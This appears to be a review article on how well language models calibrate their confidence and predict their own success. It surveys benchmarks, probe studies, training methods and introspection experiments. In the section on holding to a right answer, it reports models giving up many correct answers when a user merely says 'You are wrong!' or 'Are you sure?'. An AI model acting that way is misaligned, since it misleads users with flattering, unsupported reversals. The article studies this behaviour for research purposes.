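Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned in writing and then gave probabilities for all the options, which the team rescaled to sum to 100%. Across all six question sets, the models stated an average of 88% confidence in their favoured answer but were right 79% of the time.

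The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest Llama was underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty is enough to produce it. A model that always states 85% confidence is overconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident by 10 points on one where it gets 95% right. Whether a study finds overconfidence therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. The size of the gap on the logic puzzles is also uncertain, because the team kept only the 86 of 230 questions that all the models had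 answered in a usable form.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the actual figure was 92.0%.

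| LifeEval averages | Actual chance of success | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of difficulty, so it must have stated nearly the same confidence whatever the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overconfidence rose by 0.09 points. The chat models also stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

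LifeEval shows that a reasoning model can work out a probability and report it. This is different from noticing that its own memory of a fact is unreliable, because the uncertainty in LifeEval is about a stranger's lifespan and the difficulty is visible in the question. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, came closer to testing that with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini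 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so not all newer models are overconfident. On the unknowable questions, the strong models usually stated about 25% confidence but picked the right option far more often than that.

A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so two test-takers can score about the same even when one's stated confidence is much more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, and if it had stated 82.7% every time it would have scored $0.827\times0.173=0.143$. Its actual score was 28% lower, at about 0.10. The study's one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Always stating 70.5% would have given 0.208, so varying the estimates cut the volunteer's score by about half. By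 that comparison the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, although one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

Refusals also affect the ranking, because the team scored each one as a random answer with 25% confidence. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds.

### The same answer, from the model or from the user

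In a chat, a model usually states its confidence in an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. They showed a model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one version the answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it was in the user's turn. The table shows how many points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

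| | Number | Verbal scale | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU multiple choice | 18.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 16.5 | 19.6 | 7.5 |
| Six open models, GSM8K maths | 10.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 8.0 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU multiple choice | 11.2 | 22.2 | 7.6 |

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. On the multiple-choice questions, it was 1.5 points when Llama 3.1 70B stated its confidence as a number and 46 points when Qwen3 30B used the verbal scale.

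A model could reasonably be more confident in an answer it chose, since having chosen it is some evidence for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models likewise take an answer in their own turn as a sign that they were confident in it. But in the multiple-choice test, the team placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have picked most of these answers. The stated confidences for a question's four options should have added up to 100%, but the totals were between about 198% and 315%, depending on the format. With the answers in the user's turn, the totals were still between 135% and 243%.

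The two versions also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which could account for some of the gap.

Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the format. Much of this follows from the design, because only one option in four is right. Average confidence should therefore be 25%, and anything that lowers confidence across the board brings it closer to that. But the team also found an especially large difference for some wrong answers, which the model rated close to 0% when they appeared as the user's and up to 60% when they appeared as its own. That would improve discrimination too, but the paper gives no AUROC.

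Asking an assistant "How sure are you?" right after it answers is therefore a poor way to find out how likely the answer is to be right. Pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right should give a lower and usually better calibrated number. Another option is to ask for the assistant's confidence before it answers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that doing this, with the answer requested in a separate prompt, significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

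### People and chatbots

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people by giving both the same tasks, which included predicting American football results and Oscar winners, identifying quick sketches, and answering trivia questions. They used the free public versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku available when they collected the data, starting in late 2023.

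Neither the models nor the people were consistently better at judging their own forecasts. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%. Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, while people estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%. None of them could distinguish their correct football predictions from their incorrect ones very well, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. For the Oscars, ChatGPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for both people and Gemini.

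The difference was clearer with the sketches. After practicing on five drawings with feedback, each participant estimated how many of the next 20 they would identify. They then guessed all 20 without feedback, rated their confidence in each guess, and estimated again how many they had identified.

| | Right, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
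| ChatGPT-4, 30 runs | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

After the task, people estimated their scores more accurately. The typical gap between a person's estimate and score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's grew from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini got about one sketch right but afterward raised its estimate from 10 to 14.

ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses still helped separate right guesses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79 for people. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on how hard a task felt, a cue that chatbots presumably lack. This may explain why people improved, but it does not fully explain why ChatGPT got worse. ChatGPT had already rated its confidence in every guess, but it did not carry that information over into its estimate of the total.

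Across all five tasks, chatbots judged themselves about as accurately as people did, or slightly better, and both tended to be overconfident. ChatGPT and Gemini stood out for failing to adjust their confidence afterwards. The Claude models took part only in the two question-answering tasks. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, describes Sonnet as less overconfident than its peers. The samples of chatbot runs were small, people earned a bonus for accurate estimates, and newer assistants have long since replaced the versions tested.

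### Holding to a right answer

Laban and colleagues (2023) found that asking models "Are you sure?" often made them change their answers and lowered their accuracy overall. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

| | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped | Right after "You are wrong!" | Right answers dropped |
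|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 166 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 114 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 | 49 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 77 | 14 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong and corrected only 11 of its 69 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers when asked if it was sure, but kept most of them when flatly contradicted. A model that weighed the objection as evidence should react more strongly to the contradiction, so GPT-5.2 was probably responding to the phrasing.

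Saadat and Nemzer, of the technology company TELUS Digital, did not report the models' settings, such as how long they could reason. They also had no control in which the model answered a second time without being challenged, so some of the changes may be random. But randomness is unlikely to explain 72 or 93 lost answers, because the same models lost far fewer under the other challenge.

In a separate follow-up, the models stated their confidence from 1 to 100. Saadat and Nemzer added this number to a model's score if its answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. This rule is a poor test of calibration, because a model that is right more often than not does well by always saying 100. Still, with 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones, GPT-5.2 could have scored at most $(133-67)\times100=6{,}600$ by stating the same confidence every time. It scored 8,543, so its confidence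 must have been higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded its equivalent limit of 6,200, scoring 7,876. Both models could partly tell which of their answers were right when asked for a number, but they abandoned many of the right ones under pressure.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models are more confident in their own answers, and GPT-5.2 showed both effects. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the user presented an answer without arguing for it, whereas here the user objected. In both, the model's apparent certainty depended on the roles in the conversation as well as on the answer.

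### Is the signal missing, or just badly reported?

Even when a model's stated confidence is inaccurate, the model may have a good estimate of its own accuracy that it fails to put into words. Tests of stated confidence would then understate how much it knows about its own accuracy.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for this view. The researchers looked for directions in a model's activations, which are patterns across many activations that together track some quantity. One direction carried well-calibrated information about whether the answer was right, and another carried the confidence the model was about to state. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When the researchers read the information in the first direction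 and adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched it, calibration error fell substantially in every model they tested.

The angle alone proves less than it may seem to. If $h$ is the model's activations on a question and $u$ and $v$ are the two directions, the readings are $u\cdot h$ and $v\cdot h$, and their covariance across questions is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u\cdot h,\;v\cdot h)=u^{\top}\Sigma\,v,$$

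where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Stated confidence can therefore still carry information about accuracy. The stronger evidence is that the adjustment worked, although finding an accuracy signal, like training a probe, takes answers marked right or wrong.

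The abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also support the reply, because the models' choices to answer or abstain reflected information in their token probabilities that was missing from their stated confidence.

Other results fit the reply less well. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar ECEs, with stated confidence often slightly better. The comparison gave stated confidence an advantage, because the token probabilities were measured after the models had written out their reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the probability of the token "C" is close to 100% even if its reasoning was weak. Still, the result shows that token probability is not always the better guide to whether an answer is right, and post-training can distort it too.

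Inaccurate stated confidence matters less if the numbers vary. A user with a record of results could rescale ChatGPT's stated confidence in its sketch guesses, but this wouldn't work for a small model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer. A developer could still look for a difference between that model's right and wrong answers in its activations or in repeated samples, but a user who sees only one reply can't do either.

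## Can a model tell before answering whether it will be right?

An estimate of success is most useful before a model answers, because the system can still look something up, pass the question to a stronger model or decline. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) was the first paper to study this at length. It tested base models of four sizes, from 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. The models first chose among given answers, then judged answers they had proposed themselves, and finally predicted, without seeing an answer, whether they would get a question right.

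### Judging a proposed answer

On large collections of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the 52-billion-parameter model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. This was true even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are based on common misconceptions. This calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter.

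A model can answer a multiple-choice question just by comparing the options. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is right only if every other option is wrong. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model picked the new option too rarely even after 20 examples. It did much better when the prompt showed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false. Its probabilities were then well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

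P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked this true-or-false question about an answer it has just given. Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples from the same dataset, it was reasonably well calibrated, although the examples helped less with discrimination. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

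Models have trouble catching their own mistakes because they write answers they already rate as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers. Showing a model five of its own answers to a question before asking whether one was right also improved its judgments of short answers. For example, a model judging "James Monroe" as the third US president might see that two of its other attempts named Thomas Jefferson. The extra answers helped less with computer code and worked maths solutions, where two correct attempts can look quite different.

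### Predicting success with no answer in view

P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer. To train a model to predict it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and marked the answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". For a prediction of $p$, the loss on those 30 copies is

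$$L(p)=-20\ln p-10\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=2/3$, the share of right answers. The target is therefore the model's expected accuracy on the question, which Yang and colleagues later called capability.

The prediction comes from a value head, a small extra output layer that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability. Training changed the whole model as well as this layer, so the results show that a model can learn to predict its success, but they are weaker evidence of what it could have reported before training. The team also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments were disappointing.

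A model's P(IK) can be high even when it has no knowledge in the usual sense. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. Since 74 of those numbers are composite, a model that picks one of the 100 at random will usually be right.

On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well P(IK) distinguished questions the model usually got right from the rest, both after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of task.

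| AUROC of P(IK) | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, versus 0.042 after training on arithmetic too. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its errors on new tasks were mostly underconfidence, but on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, the model went from underconfident to overconfident after the broader training.

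P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the model had trained only on questions without accompanying text. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across many trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

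A predictor that reacted to any extra text would pass that test, so the experiments with hints are more informative. Kadavath and colleagues added partial or complete solutions to GSM8K problems, and P(IK) generally rose as the hint revealed more. Hints taken from the model's own failed solutions also raised it, but less than correct ones did. Hints for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) evidently depended at least partly on the hints' content.

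These results don't establish that P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows, since a good estimate of how hard a question is for any model would produce much of the same pattern. The work also dealt almost entirely with base models. In a brief test of an assistant trained from them with human feedback, the multiple-choice probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three sets of questions largely corrected them. The team did not run the P(IK) experiments on that assistant.

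### A signal at the end of the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar signal without changing the model. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five of them post-trained. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, let it answer, and averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right and wrong. The difference between these averages gives a direction $w$, and a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

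$$s(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so this method tests discrimination only.

The direction came from TriviaQA. The table averages the reported AUROCs over the six models and compares the direction with the confidence the models stated when asked how likely they were to answer correctly.

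| AUROC, average of six models | Direction learned from trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 |

For most of these models, then, the activations contained usable information about whether the answer would be right that the stated confidence did not reflect. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.91) than the direction did (0.84). The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used answers marked right or wrong to find it but gave the models no such answers to help them state their confidence. However, about 160 questions were enough to find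 a reasonably good direction.

The direction may track the model's confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions had lower scores than the ones they attempted and got wrong. But the direction may simply track how famous a person is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores, which fits either explanation. Fame is a good guide to whether a model knows someone's birth year, but it might be a poor guide to whether the model knows an obscure detail of a famous person's life.

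The direction was almost useless on GSM8K, and exactly at chance for Llama 3.3 70B. Directions learned from a question set's own examples generally worked on that set, so the activations probably contain some information about success at maths that a direction learned from trivia questions misses. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, which is low for several of them and suggests that they answered with little or no written working.

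A more basic difference between the two kinds of question may be how much the model has computed by the time it finishes reading. When a model reads "What is 5 plus 2?", its activations at the question mark may already contain the answer, so the probe could be judging an answer the model hasn't written yet. For a word problem with several steps, the model still has most of the computation to do.

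### Models that reason before they reply

This difference is a serious obstacle with reasoning models, because a model asked for its chance of success can solve the problem in its reasoning first. A high AUROC would then show that the model can check its own work, but not that it can predict success before attempting the problem. Researchers can instruct the model not to solve the problem, but this is hard to enforce. Some commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot verify that the model complied.

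Barkan and colleagues avoided this by setting the reasoning budget to zero, but a model without reasoning differs from the one people use. It is also unclear whether the model should predict its success with reasoning or without it. Researchers can avoid asking the model for a prediction by reading its activations at the end of the question. One of the six models in *No Answer Needed*, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen 32B, had been trained to reason, but the team prompted it like the others, so its results provide little evidence about forecasts of success after long reasoning.

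Another solution is to train the model to commit to a number first. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did this at Cohere Labs with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each response began with a confidence estimate, continued with the reasoning and the answer, and ended with a second estimate. If the model makes $N$ attempts at a problem and $c_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right, the two estimates earn the rewards

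$$R_{\text{before}}=1-\Bigl(p_{\text{before}}-\frac1N\sum_{j}c_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad R_{\text{after}}=1-(p_{\text{after}}-c_i)^2.$$

The first estimate is therefore trained on the model's capability, and the second on the correctness of the response it has just given.

The first estimate was hard to train because the training method compares attempts at the same problem, which all share one target for that estimate. If the model gives similar numbers each time, the rewards barely differ and it learns little. Finlay and colleagues found that the first estimates collapsed to a few values unless training began with them, for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model.

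They compared their method with simplified versions of earlier ones on maths problems with numerical answers.

| Estimate trained | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After answering only | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both (scores for the later one) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The larger model trained to give only an early estimate behaved like Model A in the ten-task example. It was right 82.8% of the time, so stating 82.8% for every problem would have given it a Brier score of $0.828\times0.172=0.142$. Its actual score was no better, at 0.143. Its ECE was excellent, but its estimates could not distinguish the problems it would solve from those it would fail.

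This doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, because the training problem that Finlay and colleagues describe could have caused the same collapse. The scores for their own method don't settle the question either, because they cover only the estimate made after answering. On question sets outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence moved slightly in the right direction between the two estimates, rising by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong.

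### Rating a whole task

The obvious way to forecast how well a model will do a kind of work, such as reviewing a thousand insurance claims, is to describe the job and ask the model how good it would be. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 31 tables of data from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. A model read one row, perhaps a person's answers to a health survey, and estimated the probability of an outcome such as high blood pressure. The team measured success by AUROC, which is how well the predictions separated rows with the outcome from rows without it.

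Before seeing any rows of data, each model read a description of the task and either rated its skill, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1, or predicted its AUROC. The smaller models' ratings (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) were weakly related or unrelated to how well they did. GPT-4o's were somewhat informative.

The model's predictions for individual rows were a better guide to whether it would succeed, even without checking them against the right answers. A model that doesn't understand a task often gives nearly the same probability for every row, so Ren and colleagues measured how widely its predictions spread. Of all the indicators they tried, this spread tracked success best in all four models. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's success across the tables and 27% of Llama's. They then had the models predict other columns of the same tables, for 316 tasks in all.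 GPT-4o-mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 across all the tasks and 0.84 on those where its predictions had a standard deviation of at least 0.4.

Some tasks with a wide spread still went badly. The spread is also not advance confidence in the strict sense, because the model has to make many predictions first. Its advantage is that it can be measured without knowing the correct outcomes. ChatGPT's sketch guesses followed a similar pattern in the study by Cash and colleagues. Its confidence in single guesses was informative, but its estimate of the total was poor.

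Models have difficulty rating their own skill partly because it doesn't closely follow subject matter. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between tables, and the other 81% was between columns of the same table. A model could therefore be right that it knows a lot about health surveys and still do badly at predicting a particular survey answer.

### Tasks that combine several skills

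Forecasting is even harder when a task requires more than one skill. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of two independent parts right, it has only a 49% chance of getting both right. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, on tasks that paired two of eight areas, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and factual knowledge. In a separate conversation, each model rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would get the task right.

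Wang summarises the results with a compositional calibration error, which subtracts the error of a model's forecast in one area from the error of its forecast for the combined task:

$$\mathrm{CCE}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Bigl(\bigl|\hat p_{\text{both}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{both}}\bigr|-\bigl|\hat p_{\text{one}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{one}}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the forecast and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the actual accuracy. The error ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 for 15 models on about 25 tasks, and from 0.434 to 0.758 for all 16 models on 112 tasks. Wang concludes that every model fails to predict its performance on combined tasks.

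The size of these numbers is misleading. Each model answered a task once, with the randomness turned off, so its accuracy on that task seems to have been either 0 or 1. If the chance of success is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected error of the forecast is then

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

If a model solves half of the tasks ($q=0.5$), its expected error is 0.5 whatever it forecasts, even if it is perfectly calibrated and forecasts 50%. If its forecasts for single areas were close to its average accuracy in those areas, little would be subtracted and its compositional error would also be about 0.5. Wang does not explain where the single-area forecasts came from, so that part is hard to check.

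A calibrated forecaster's expected error is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.5. Scores well above that, such as Mixtral 8x22B's 0.758, therefore indicate bad forecasts. But six of the 12 models with individual results on the larger set scored between 0.434 and 0.490, which does not by itself indicate bad forecasts. Wang notes that the confidence intervals all exclude zero, but this is not evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated model would not be expected to score zero.

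The plain averages are better evidence. On the 112 tasks, every model stated a mean confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% right, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. It is less certain that combining skills caused this. On questions from single areas, where the models expressed confidence by betting points on their answers, their mean Brier score was 0.315, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Their confidence was therefore already poor on questions that didn't require combining skills.

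## Does a model know more about itself than an outside observer could?

A model may predict its own success accurately only because it can tell which questions are hard for any model. Researchers test for self-knowledge by comparing the model with an outside observer, usually another model. Both get the same question and the same record of the first model's past behavior. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may have information about itself that the observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Accurate predictions are not evidence of self-knowledge if the observer's are at least as accurate.

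Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison on P(IK), the forecasts of success that they had trained their models to make. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes those results as mixed but generally positive. If models have no privileged access to their own knowledge and abilities, a company that wants to know when its assistant will fail might do better to train a separate predictor than to ask the assistant.

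### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access using simpler facts than whether a model will succeed at a task. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict something about its reply, such as whether it would be an even number or what its second character would be. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Models not trained for this task did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer, so the team trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same examples, then tested all of them on new kinds of prompt.

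| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

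The training examples contained only each model's most likely behaviour, yet the trained models also learned how likely the alternatives were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts itself well, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average deviation from 23.0 to 8.7. Training a model on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

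Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally computing the reply it would give and then working out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, since a model cannot compute a whole story before it writes the first word. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

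Self-simulation is less useful for predicting success. A model that internally arrives at "Sydney" as the capital of Australia can report the word's second letter, but whether the answer is right depends on a fact outside the model. At best, the model can use how strongly it favours Sydney as a clue. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o on the test that came closest to measuring reliability, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

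### The objection from similarity

A model could be the best predictor of its own behaviour simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test must include observers that are almost identical to the model. If such an observer predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, Llama's advantage over less similar models would come from similarity rather than privileged access to itself.

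They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For two sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly from its probabilities:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log p(s_1)-\log p(s_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, which gives a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, they then correlated the preferences $A$ expressed when asked with the preferences in $B$'s probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis fits

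$$r\bigl(\Delta^{A}_{\text{asked}},\,\Delta^{B}_{\text{direct}}\bigr)=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(A,B)+\gamma\,[A=B],$$

where the last term applies only when a model is paired with itself. Privileged access would make $\gamma$ positive.

In tests on 294 sentence pairs, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Asking models which of two words was the better continuation gave the same result, even for random sequences of words, which have no right answer that could lead the models to agree.

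These results conflict less with Binder and colleagues' than they seem to, because Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training. But the objection still applies to the trained models, because Binder and colleagues did not include a near-twin as an observer. In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although it had received no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. This shows that the predictions followed the change, but it does not answer the objection, because the changed model still resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version. Training a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour would be a more direct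 test.

Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic accepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. But Lindsey calls this self-modelling, because a model can do it by running its usual computation on a hypothetical prompt, without representing anything about its own state. Lindsey reserves "introspection" for reports about internal states. To count, such a report must be accurate and causally depend on the state it describes. The model must also represent that state internally before putting it into words, and must not infer it by reading its own output.

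To test whether a model's reports about its internal states depend causally on those states, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In these cases, they reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it to them. Some of these models' statements about their internal states therefore depend on those states, though not reliably. But an injected concept is very different from a gap in knowledge, so the experiment does not show that stated confidence depends on internal states in the same way.

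*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) offers another definition of introspection, which Lindsey finds compelling. It requires a process that reveals internal states more reliably than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Under this definition, someone who reads a thermometer and reports a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

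They applied this definition to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They did no better than chance at judging sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures, whether the sentences were their own or another model's.

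Sensing its own temperature is a hard test for a model because the software applies that setting after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can detect the setting only through the words that get picked. A model's knowledge of a subject, however, affects its computation directly. Failing to sense the temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can sense that it lacks a fact.

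### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would get right. When the predictors were given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When they were also given Llama's answer, Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's, presumably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

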